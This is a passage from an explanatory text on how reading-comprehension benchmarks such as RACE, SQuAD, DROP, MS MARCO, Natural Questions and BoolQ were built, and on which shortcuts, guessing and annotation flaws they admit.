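H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the system gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25, H is 2 and N is 4. A good comprehension question should produce these values when the passage is missing. If the system is certain of one option, H is 0 and N is 1.

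Take the exam question about the Harnwick council. Suppose that a system without the passage gives 0.7 to the option that the council put a library ahead of the bridge, perhaps because councils often face that complaint, and 0.1 to each of the others. Then:

- The likely option contributes −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 = 0.36 bits.
- Each of the other three contributes −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.33 bits, or 1.00 together.
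- H is therefore 1.36, and N = 2^1.36, or about 2.6.

The question has four options but works like one with between two and three. That estimate is meaningful only if the system's probabilities are realistic. Liusie and colleagues found their systems slightly overconfident, so they adjusted the probabilities until average confidence matched accuracy.

They also measured how much the passage helps by subtracting the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it. If the same system assigned the correct option a probability of 0.97 after reading about Harnwick, and 0.01 to each of the others, its entropy would fall from 1.36 to 0.24 bits, a gain of about 1.1 bits. The gain was negative for a small share of RACE++ questions. The system did badly on these without the passage, because the passage contradicted what people usually expect. Such questions are useful for testing whether a system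 reads, since general knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

Three graduate students then answered questions without the passages. They averaged 92% on the 100 questions where the system's confidence was highest and 32% on the 100 where it was lowest. Seeing the passage improved their accuracy by about 70 points on the questions where the measure predicted a large benefit, and by less than 25 points where it predicted a small one. This shows that people can use the shortcut too. But the two sets of 100 are the extremes of a test set of 5,642 questions, so the 92% applies to the questions that are easiest to guess, not to RACE++ as a whole. Graduate students also know more than the pupils for whom the teachers wrote the questions.

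Exam material varies in how easy it is to guess. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, used systems trained on RACE++ to answer questions from DREAM, a set of dialogues from English exams with three options per question. Accuracy was 46.1% without the dialogue and 86.0% with it, compared with 33.3% for chance. When they gave a system increasing portions of each RACE++ passage, its accuracy rose roughly in a straight line, which suggests that the teachers spread their questions across the whole text.

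### Students who never saw the passage

Psychologists had found the same thing in people three decades earlier. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, gave 197 college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task depended substantially on things other than understanding the passages. A follow-up on a revised version of the test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, found the same pattern and judged more than 60% of the questions flawed.

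Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able secondary-school students which strategies they had used to answer without the passages. The most common strategies, which were also the most successful, were choosing answers that fitted the other questions and working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. According to Education Week (1994), the researchers compared 350 students who had no passages with 10,000 who had taken the test normally. The group without passages did worse, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

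Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, who defended the SAT, disagreed with Katz and colleagues about what such results mean. In 1994 they tried to predict each question's difficulty from 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. As Katz and colleagues summarise it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, and the question features explained little. If the passage were irrelevant, its features should not matter so much.

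Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, also argued that removing the passages creates an artificial situation. Students guessed better when they had more questions about the same missing passage, because they could combine the clues, and the correlation between scores with and without the passage also rose. Katz and colleagues had taken that correlation as a sign that the test measures something other than reading, but Freedle and Kostin thought it suggested that students look for a coherent theme in both situations, which is part of what good readers do.

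Their defence has some force for human candidates, because an exam has to rank people, and the ranking still holds if good readers are also good at piecing together a missing passage. That link between abilities exists in people but may not exist in machines. The ELECTRA system also guessed under harder conditions than the students, because it saw one question at a time and could not combine clues from several. A current language model that receives all the questions about a passage in one prompt could use the students' strategies as well as its own knowledge. The SAT now has a single question for each short passage, so candidates can no longer combine clues across questions.

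### Cambridge exams by level

Unlike RACE, the public Cambridge dataset records how people answered its questions. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2023) used these records to compare real candidates with ELECTRA, a system trained only on RACE++. It analysed 448 questions, each answered by at least 100 people, at levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (close to full mastery).

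| Level | Questions | Average candidate | System with passage | System without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 59.0% | 90.4% | 50.4% |
| B2 | 222 | 60.9% | 73.4% | 48.6% |
| C1 | 72 | 61.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| C2 | 39 | 68.6% | 64.1% | 48.7% |

Candidates score about the same at every level because they choose the exam that suits their ability. The same system takes all four exams, so its accuracy falls as the exams get harder. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the level of the exam and of the people in the comparison. The comparison also depends on which human score is used. The average candidate was right about 60% of the time, but the option that most candidates chose was right about 90% of the time at every level.

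The system's accuracy without the passage stays at about 50% from B1 to C2. Liusie and colleagues conclude that the harder exams are harder because they demand more comprehension, as the examiners intended. The passage added 40 points to the system's accuracy at B1 but only 5.5 points at C1, which is 4 questions out of 72. The system scored 56.9% at C1 but could get most of that without the text, so the score alone would overstate its comprehension. The top two levels have few questions, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

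### Mistakes in the exam papers

Professional examiners discard questions that fail in trials, but many of RACE's questions come from ordinary school exams on public websites. Zyrianova and colleagues checked the 3,424 content questions from the high-school test set against the usual rules for exam writing. Only 200 had no problem in the passage, the question or the options.

That number makes the questions look worse than they are. A missing or extra space counts as a problem, and 2,160 of the questions failed only because of their passages. About 61% of the questions had a problem in the most serious category, but that category includes ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes, which a person or a language model can usually read past. One of the three researchers did most of the marking, so another annotator might have judged some questions differently.

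Faults in the options matter more. In 283 questions the options overlapped, as "in England" and "in Europe" would, so more than one could be defensible. Zyrianova and colleagues also cite a 2020 check in which human judges agreed unanimously that 18% of the questions had no unique correct answer. That is about three times the 5.8% that Lai and colleagues had labelled as ambiguous or lacking enough information. If the higher figure is right, a system that scores well above 90% on RACE is guessing the expected answer to some of these flawed questions.

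RACE also gives one score for many different skills. Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, object that it mixes stories with informational texts without labelling them, although the two require somewhat different skills. For their own benchmark, FairytaleQA, they hired five people with degrees in education, psychology or cognitive science, who wrote 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales. They labelled each question with what it tests, such as a character's feelings, the cause of an event or a prediction. The teachers who wrote RACE's questions may also have known what each one tested, but they left no record of it. FairytaleQA is smaller, with about a ninth as many questions as RACE.

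### Quiz questions with documents added later

Quiz writers, unlike exam writers, expect people to answer from memory. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took 95,956 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for documents to go with them. They searched Bing for each question and kept up to ten web pages, excluding trivia sites. They also collected the Wikipedia articles about people and things named in the question, then discarded every document, from either source, that did not contain the answer.

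A document can contain the answer without supporting it. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A web page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film contains the answer but doesn't mention the campaign. A person checked a sample and found that the documents gave enough information to answer about 80% of the questions paired with Wikipedia articles and 75% of those paired with web pages. Joshi and colleagues report the 80% as human performance, next to 40% for the best system they tested in 2017, but like the ceiling for RACE, the 80% mostly measures the quality of the data.

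Writing the questions before finding the documents kept the writers from copying the documents' wording. In a sample of questions with Wikipedia documents, 69% had a different sentence structure from the passage that answered them, and about 40% required information from several sentences. The questions average 14 words and contain many clues, though a reader may need only one clue. To name the man who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City, a reader only needs to know who founded the city.

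In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, mostly the names of people, places and things. A system trained on Wikipedia has probably met many of these facts before, so it may answer a quiz question correctly from memory without reading the document. SearchQA, a dataset from the same year, has the same weakness. It pairs questions from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* with short extracts from Google search results.

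### Exam questions and the models of 2025 and 2026

ELECTRA's 85% on RACE++ was about double the best RACE score of 2017, although the two test sets differ slightly. Newer models do better than many people on reading exams. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, beat human test-takers on several parts of a reading test where people scored between 81.7% and 89.8%. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) also found that large models were highly accurate on school tests in reading, history and economics.

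Exams designed for teenagers therefore no longer distinguish between strong models as they do between pupils. When nearly every strong model answers nearly every question correctly, the few remaining errors may reflect faults in the answer key. RACE has been public since 2017, so models may also score higher because its questions were in their training data. RACE can still identify a weak model, but a difference of one or two points between strong models is very little evidence of which one reads better.

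Some researchers now ask models to predict which questions students will find difficult, to help examiners. The results suggest that models and students find different things hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates with real results on the Cambridge questions, SAT reading questions and two other exams, and found only weak agreement. Other researchers ask models to take the exam in place of students. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), nearly all the simulated students answer the easy questions correctly, so their answers don't reliably measure how easy each question is. The paper also cites a study in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions.

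## What does a question that a paid worker writes from a passage test?

Exam papers supply carefully written questions, but benchmark makers cannot choose what those questions test or order more of them. They can do both by paying people to write questions. Many hire through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money, and give each worker a passage, instructions and a time limit. SQuAD is the best-known benchmark made this way. Several later benchmarks each changed one step of SQuAD's procedure to fix a fault, but most of these changes introduced a new one.

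### How SQuAD's workers wrote their questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest by the links between articles. They removed images, tables and paragraphs of fewer than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. The workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of at least 97%.

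Each worker saw one paragraph at a time and spent about four minutes writing up to five questions about it. For each question, the worker highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it. Workers earned $9 an hour, or 60 cents a paragraph, which is 12 cents a question for someone who wrote all five. Every paragraph had a reminder above it to write hard questions in the worker's own words, and the page disabled copying and pasting.

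Other workers then answered the development and test questions, so that each question had at least three answers. These workers could leave a question unanswered if they found no answer in the paragraph, and at least one of them did so for 2.6% of the questions.

One paragraph states that precipitation "falls under gravity" and that its main forms "include drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail". Workers asked, "What causes precipitation to fall?" and also asked for a main form of precipitation "besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail". The second question repeats the paragraph's list without graupel, so it is close to a cloze question even though a person wrote it.

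Even with copy and paste disabled, a worker could read a sentence in the paragraph and type its words into the question. The worker also had to mark an answer in the paragraph, so every question had an answer there.

### What the money buys

The same constraints make the data clean. Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 6.1% of 192 sampled questions to be ambiguous. Faulty questions were much more common in CNN/Daily Mail and TriviaQA. Span answers are also easy to score, and collecting answers from other workers makes the scoring more robust.

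Paying writers also lets a benchmark's makers choose which skills to test, because the makers write the instructions. They can ask for questions that require arithmetic, for example, or questions about what a pronoun refers to.

SQuAD asked workers only for hard questions in their own words, and these instructions partly worked. All 192 sampled questions differed in wording or grammar from the sentence containing the answer. A third used a synonym, and 64.1% had a different sentence structure, but only 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences.

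### Finding the answer by matching words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a shortcut that works on many of these questions. One is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building went on in many palaces and churches, then lists some of the best examples with their dates, including "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)".

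A careful reader connects the two sentences to see that the dates refer to building work. A program can skip that in two steps:

1. "When" calls for a date, so it considers only the dates in the passage.
2. It chooses the date closest to the question's other important words, "St. Kazimierz Church".

The first step works especially well for dates and numbers, which make up about a fifth of SQuAD's answers, because a paragraph usually contains only a few of them.

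Weissenborn and colleagues built a small neural network, FastQA, around this idea. A plain version had a token F1 of 58.2 out of 100 on the development questions. The score rose to 71.8 when they marked each word of the passage to show whether it also appears in the question. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test questions, close to the 77.9 of the best rival single system on SQuAD's public ranking in December 2016. The researchers checked 50 of its correct answers by hand and found that the shortcut would have produced 44 of them. It also accounted for 35 of 55 wrong answers. For example, when a question asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, instead of Taoism.

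The 44 answers that fit the shortcut do not prove how FastQA works, since a system that does something cleverer could also have given them. The errors are better evidence, because a system that had understood the question about the Yuan would not have named a kind of Buddhism.

*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports an even simpler test, which ignores answer types. A program scored each sentence of a passage by the words it shared with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and picked the sentence with the highest total. On SQuAD, 79.4% of the sentences it picked contained the answer. SQuAD's paragraphs are short, so the researchers also joined neighbouring paragraphs into longer passages. With nine paragraphs joined, about 40 sentences, the program still found the right sentence 71.0% of the time. Shared words are therefore enough to find the sentence containing the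 answer for most SQuAD questions, although a system still has to decide which words of that sentence to return.

### Adding a sentence that looks like the answer

A program that relies on matching words should go wrong when another sentence shares the question's words but concerns something else. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on 1,000 SQuAD questions by adding one such sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made the sentences in four steps:

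1. A program changed the question so that it asked about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
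4. Five workers corrected the grammar separately, and three others removed any version that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer.

This left up to five sentences for each question. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried them all on each system and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In a milder test, they added one of the sentences at random.

| Token F1 out of 100 | Average of 16 systems | People |
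|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The worst of up to five added sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The bottom row overstates the damage for both systems and people. Anyone who answers the same question five times has five chances to make a mistake, and only 27.3% of the human errors in that test came from the added sentence. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and there the added sentence lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the systems' scores by almost 29.

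In the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. These systems were more likely to still answer correctly when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph word for word. For the strongest of the four, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

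Training on such examples helped mainly against the same kind of alteration. A version of BiDAF, a neural reader from 2016, scored 34.8 on the altered paragraphs and 70.4 after training with similar added sentences. When Jia and Liang put the new sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and drew the fake answers from a different list, the retrained system's score fell to 39.2. Apparently it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid certain names as answers.

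All sixteen systems are from 2016 and 2017, long before current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a machine can do in 2026 but better evidence of what SQuAD measures. A system could score 80 on SQuAD without being able to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only looks similar, because the original paragraphs rarely required it to.

### The habits of individual writers

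A few workers often write most of a dataset, and each has favourite phrases and kinds of question. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether BERT, the 2018 language model, picks up those habits. They used three datasets that record who wrote each item:

- OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions based on science facts, by 84 writers. One of them wrote 24% of the questions.
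- CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, by 132 writers.
- MNLI has pairs of sentences, by 380 writers. The worker reads one sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

Adding a writer ID to each item raised accuracy in all three datasets, from 52.2% to 56.4% in OpenBookQA and by less than two points in the other two. BERT could also often identify a productive writer from the text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers.

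Geva and colleagues then set aside all the questions by five of the less productive writers, trained BERT on the rest and tested it on the questions they had set aside. They repeated this with five different groups of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random set of the same size. On CommonsenseQA, it fell by almost 10 points for one group and rose for others. It changed little on MNLI.

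Some writers might ask harder questions than others. To check, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of a productive writer's questions into the training set. BERT's accuracy on that writer's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not especially hard, and BERT had needed to see how that person wrote.

None of the three datasets has passages like SQuAD's, so the size of the effect in SQuAD is unknown. SQuAD puts each article entirely in the training portion or entirely in a test portion, but one worker could still write questions for both. The effect may be smaller in SQuAD because it is much larger than OpenBookQA, and MNLI, the largest of the three datasets, showed the smallest effect. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions, which is easy to arrange if planned before hiring.

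### Hiding the text from the writer

SQuAD's questions echo the passage because workers read it as they wrote. For NewsQA, which uses 12,744 CNN articles, Trischler and colleagues showed question writers only the headline and summary points of each article. The writers had to ask about something they would want to learn from the full story. For a story about women who shared the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize, sample questions were "Who were the prize winners?" and "What country were the prize winners from?" Trischler and colleagues rejected questions that repeated too much of the summary.

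Different workers then read the article and either highlighted an answer, marked the question as nonsense, or reported that the article did not answer it. When they disagreed, a third group chose the best answer or rejected them all.

The program that picks sentences by shared words found the right one for only 35.4% of NewsQA's questions. It had scored 71.0% on SQuAD paragraphs joined to about the length of a NewsQA article, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap could come from hiding the text from the question writers or from using news instead of Wikipedia, and this comparison can't separate the two. Trischler and colleagues also sorted 1,000 questions from each dataset by what a reader must do to answer them.

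| What the question requires | NewsQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the same words | 32.7% | 39.8% |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| Inferring the answer from incomplete information | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Combining several sentences | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous, or not enough information | 6.4% | 5.4% |

The shift is moderate, and nearly 60% of NewsQA's questions still fall in the two easiest groups. A worker who has read the summary points already knows the gist of the story, and the article often repeats it in similar words.

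Hiding the text also made the answers less certain. The same four people answered 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and their token F1 was 0.694 on NewsQA and 0.807 on SQuAD. Many of the differences between answers are trivial, as on SQuAD, but some NewsQA questions don't fit the article. "Whose mother is moving to the White House?" refers to Michelle Obama's mother, but the article calls her Barack Obama's mother-in-law and does not mention Michelle. Even after the third group voted, 14% of the NewsQA questions had no answer that two workers agreed on, and Trischler and colleagues left those out of their experiments.

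*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses 652 pages of UK government guidance on matters where people really do need answers, such as visas and funeral payments. The question writers saw only each page's table of contents and opening subsection, which is usually an overview. They listed three attributes of a person whom the policy might affect, then invented a situation and a question for that person. Sun and colleagues found that workers who lived in the UK wrote better questions because they knew the policies.

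In one example, a dog owner forgot to clean up after a labrador and asks how much the fine could be. The guidance gives one amount for an on-the-spot fine and a maximum ten times higher if the case goes to court. Each amount is correct under its own condition, so the system must return both amounts with their conditions. SQuAD's format does not allow such an answer. A writer who had read the rule would probably have named the condition in the question.

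Finding these answers was hard work. Sun and colleagues trained the answerers one by one, let them reword unclear questions, and had another group merge the results. They also had workers write 325 extra questions by moving a condition into the situation. The final dataset has about 3,400 questions, far fewer than SQuAD, and 149 of its questions have no answer in the document. The best system of 2021 answered 64.9% of the yes/no questions correctly, while always answering yes would have scored 62.2%. A small group of people scored 91.4%. When systems also had to give the conditions, they scored best by never giving any, which suggests that they had not learned when an answer depends on a condition.

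The writers did not know the answers, which makes their questions closer to information-seeking ones, but they wrote the questions as an assignment and invented the need behind them.

### Questions written to have no answer

Hiding the text produces a few unanswerable questions by accident, but for SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked workers to write them. The workers, paid $10.50 an hour, spent about seven minutes on each SQuAD paragraph and wrote up to five questions that had no answer in it. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a phrase that looked like the answer. The researchers showed workers the existing SQuAD questions as examples so that the new ones would look similar.

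One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, which the paragraph never gives, but a system that looks for a name near the word "treaty" will find the 1940 act.

In 2018, the strongest system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, by systems and people alike, were exactly the decoy phrase the worker had chosen. The workers' unanswerable questions were also harder than automatically produced ones. The same type of system scored 67.6 on the development set with the workers' questions, 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 when a program generated them by swapping names, numbers and opposites.

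The new, supposedly unanswerable questions were noisier than the old ones. Of 100 that Rajpurkar and colleagues checked, 7 had an answer after all. In 65 others, the writer had made the question unanswerable with a change such as a different name or date, an opposite, a negation or a phrase that the paragraph rules out. A system trained on tens of thousands of these can learn to look for a detail that does not fit, which is a useful reading skill but narrower than recognizing when a text doesn't contain the answer. In search engine logs, people who don't know the text ask unanswerable questions for other reasons.

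### Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong

Workers paid by time have little reason to write difficult questions, even when the instructions ask for them. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) enforced the request with software. While a worker typed, the model BiDAF tried to answer each question in the background, and the page accepted only questions that BiDAF got wrong. Researchers call this keeping a model in the loop, and *Beat the AI* (2020) studies the practice.

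DROP's questions are about Wikipedia passages with many numbers, especially American football reports and history articles. Workers received five passages and wrote at least 12 questions for $5, following example questions that called for adding, counting, sorting or comparing. In one passage, a painting sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. The BiDAF model returned the sale price. Collecting and checking 96,567 questions cost $60,000, or about 62 cents each.

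The best existing system, BERT, scored 32.7 on the test questions, and people scored 96.4. Dua and colleagues had set BERT up to copy a span from the passage, as in SQuAD, so it could not produce a number that the passage does not contain. On the development questions, it scored 70.1 when the answer was a single span and 14.8 when the answer was a number. About two thirds of the answers are numbers, so much of the gap between BERT and people came from the answer format and the arithmetic. A system they built that could also count, add and subtract scored 47.0. Current language models write their answers freely and can subtract one number from another, so these limits no longer apply.

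Quoref, another benchmark built with a model in the loop, tests coreference resolution, the step that caused some of the errors in CNN/Daily Mail. Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked workers for questions that can't be answered without it and used a model to reject those with easy word clues. They collected more than 24,000 questions. The best system at the time scored 70.5, and people scored 93.4.

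*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) disputes that passing such a filter proves a question requires coreference. Quoref's filter was a model trained on SQuAD, so a question could pass simply because its clues or its passage differed from SQuAD's. To test this, the researchers used a different method to write new questions on Quoref's own passages, and the best systems scored 13 to 18 points lower on them than on Quoref. Since the passages were the same, the drop must come from the questions, and some of Quoref's were probably answerable without coreference.

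The same paper repeats a broader objection that selecting questions because existing models fail on them does not make a reading test more useful. The selection depends on one program's weaknesses at one moment. Dua and colleagues chose BiDAF because it was the easiest to run, and they acknowledge that it was already out of date. The filter also removes the ordinary questions that the model can answer, so the remaining questions are a poor guide to how often a system would fail in normal use.

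A worker who keeps trying questions until a program fails may also drift towards odd or unclear ones, because programs fail on confusing questions as well as deep ones. This does not seem to have happened often in DROP, where checkers marked only 0.7% of the development and test questions as invalid and the human score is higher than SQuAD's. Clear questions can still be unnatural, though, since few readers of a match report want to know the sum of two field goals.

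But SQuAD's questions were hardly natural either, since workers wrote them from a single paragraph in about four minutes. The filter makes questions harder but doesn't change the conditions they are written under. How much the filter's distortion matters depends on the benchmark's purpose. Hard cases are more informative than a typical sample for finding out whether a system can do something at all, but, as with ReCoRD, they exaggerate the gap between people and machines.

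### Several versions of the same question

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a repair that keeps the original questions. Experts make small changes to a test question or its passage, and each changed version has its own correct answer. All the possible versions within a small distance of the original form the local decision boundary, and a contrast set is a sample of them. The system gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly, a measure called contrast consistency.

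For the Harnwick passage, the original question could be "How often does the ferry cross the river?", with the answer "every twenty minutes". Its neighbours might include:

- the same question, with a passage in which the ferry crosses every hour and a bus leaves every twenty minutes
- the question "How often did the ferry cross the river last year?", which the passage does not answer
- the question "How often will walkers have to pay for the ferry?", to which the answer is never, because it is free

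A system that looks for "every" and a number near the word "ferry" might get the original right, but it would fail on at least one of the others. Jia and Liang's added sentences work in a similar way, except that they never change the right answer, while the edits in a contrast set often do.

A system that answers 80% of items correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all four of these right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Consistency is therefore not comparable with ordinary accuracy, and it falls as the sets get larger. The method also brings back the expense that paid workers were meant to avoid, because people who understand the task have to write the variants. These writers decide which changes count as small, so a contrast set can reveal only the shortcuts they thought of.

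## What does a question from a search log test?

A search engine's log contains questions that people typed because they wanted the answer. The paid workers who wrote NewsQA's questions had not read the articles, but they asked because it was their job. A benchmark maker who starts from a log still has to decide which queries count as questions, find a passage for each and supply an answer, and each of these steps changes what the benchmark tests.

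### How Bing queries became MS MARCO

Bajaj and colleagues at Microsoft started from anonymised queries that people had put to Bing or to Cortana, the company's voice assistant. An invented example of such a query is "harnwick bridge reopening".

A classifier trained on human-labelled examples kept the queries whose users seemed to want a specific answer. It dropped the others, including navigational queries such as "harnwick council website", which people type to reach a particular page. The remaining queries still had their typos, abbreviations and clipped grammar. For example, someone who wants to know Barack Obama's age may type only "barack obama age".

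The released data does not describe the person who wrote the query, and nobody can ask them for details, so some questions cannot be settled. One user asked, "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". OSAP is a student aid programme in Ontario, and one of the retrieved passages limits it to citizens, permanent residents and protected persons. The right answer depends on which of these the user is, if any.

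Bing then searched the web for each query, and a program extracted about ten passages from the results. The passages are untidy, like web pages, and sometimes contradict each other, so a system has to weigh them. But the benchmark cannot include anything Bing missed. If Bing had found reports of the Harnwick closure but not the council's plan for a replacement, the query would have no answer. A real user could have reworded the search or looked further down the results.

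An editor read the passages and wrote an answer using only the information in them, then marked the passages the answer came from. If no passage contained an answer to the query, the editor recorded "No Answer Present". Editors sometimes found this hard, especially on unfamiliar subjects. They also had to guess what the user wanted, and no user checked whether the answer helped.

Finally, a second editor rewrote 182,669 of the answers so that a voice assistant could read them aloud. These answers had poor grammar, copied too much from a passage, or made no sense without the question. This step departs furthest from ordinary searching, since a person who types "tablespoon in cup" is probably content with "16".

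### How much of the task is copying?

Two of the tasks Bajaj and colleagues set are reading tasks. In the easier one, the system decides whether the passages answer the query and, if they do, writes the answer. In the harder one, the answer must also make sense on its own. Because people wrote the answers, the tasks seem to demand more than SQuAD does.

Weissenborn and colleagues tried their span-marking system, FastQA, on the first version of MS MARCO, which had 100,000 queries. For 67.2% of these, the answer appeared word for word in the web text. They trained FastQA on only those queries but tested it on all queries, including the roughly 7% that need a yes or no answer, which a span cannot properly express.

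Two versions of FastQA scored 32.1 and 33.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. The top single system on the public ranking in February 2017 scored 40.7. Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that a system can answer most Bing queries by extracting text, without a more complex method that composes its own sentences.

The 67.2% is better evidence for that conclusion than the scores are. A score of 33.7 is low. Bajaj and colleagues report that, on a subset of MS MARCO, returning the whole passage that best matched the reference would have scored 35.1. FastQA did well only by the standards of early 2017, when no system did much better. The result shows that the free-text format did not by itself require systems to do anything that SQuAD had not already required.

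The enlarged 2018 version was harder. BiDAF, the neural reader that DROP's makers used as a filter, scored 26.8 on the original data. On the new data it scored 15.0 on the easier task and 17.0 on the harder one, because it could not recognise unanswerable queries or use words that the passages did not contain. People scored 73.7 and 63.0 on the same two tasks. These scores are generous, because five of the best editors answered each of 1,427 questions and the scorer kept whichever answer was closest to the reference. People probably scored lower on the harder task because there are many good ways to word a full sentence.

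### One Wikipedia page and three kinds of answer

Natural Questions, which Google researchers released in 2019, uses queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period. This excludes short queries such as "harnwick bridge reopening" and questions that only one person ever asked. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *BoolQ* that a query was kept only if a Wikipedia page was among Google's first five results. This rule gives every question a fairly reliable text, but it must remove many questions about local matters, shopping or the week's news.

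A paid annotator then made three decisions:

1. Before seeing the page, the annotator judged whether the question was clear, unambiguous and asked for facts.
2. If it was, the annotator looked for one paragraph with enough information to answer it, called the long answer. If no single paragraph was enough, the answer was null.
3. Within that paragraph, the annotator marked a short answer if there was one. This could be a span, several spans, or a yes or no.

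Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, report that about 35% of the training questions have a short answer, 15% have only a long answer, and 50% have no answer. Long answers allow for questions that no short span could answer, such as how a process works. Pages average 131 paragraphs, and the system has to find the right one, whereas SQuAD supplies it.

People often disagree about these answers. When Asai and Choi compiled the figures, a single annotator had an F1 score of 73.4 out of 100 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones. Pooling the judgements of 25 annotators raised the scores to 87.2 and 75.7. ETC, one of the best systems at the time, scored 75.8 and 57.4, about the same as a single annotator.

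Asai and Choi then gave ETC the correct paragraph and the expected answer type. Its short-answer score rose to 68.3, more than ten points above a single annotator's. Once it had the right paragraph, ETC read it about as well as the task required. Systems have improved greatly since then, but the experiment still shows that the difficulty of this kind of benchmark lies in finding the paragraph and deciding whether the page answers the question at all.

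### Yes/no questions that need inference

Only about 1% of the questions in Natural Questions have a yes/no answer. To collect more of these for BoolQ, Clark and colleagues selected Google queries that began with words such as "is", "did" or "can". They then followed the Natural Questions procedure, but kept only questions with a yes/no answer and gave the system only the chosen paragraph. BoolQ has about 16,000 questions.

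Yes/no questions from a search log often test more than the ability to recognize a paraphrase, which was enough to answer fewer than 40% of the questions examined. One user asked whether Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage says that the daughter competed in the 2018 US Olympic speed skating trials, but not whether she qualified. It would surely have mentioned her qualifying, so the answer is no. Another user asked whether the television series *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House. The passage says it was filmed in Toronto, and the reader has to know that the White House is somewhere else.

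Clark and colleagues suggest two reasons why these yes/no questions need so much inference. First, people who want a simple fact ask for it directly, typing "When was Obama born?" rather than "Was Obama born in 1962?", and use yes/no questions for more complicated matters. Second, the texts rarely state that something is false, so a reader usually has to infer a "no" from a positive statement that contradicts the claim in the question.

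They also think it mattered that the annotators only had to answer the questions, not write them. Inventing the question about Blair's daughter would take a paid worker a lot of thought and imagination, but answering it is fairly easy. SQuAD asked workers for hard questions and got mostly rewordings of the passage, which supports this explanation.

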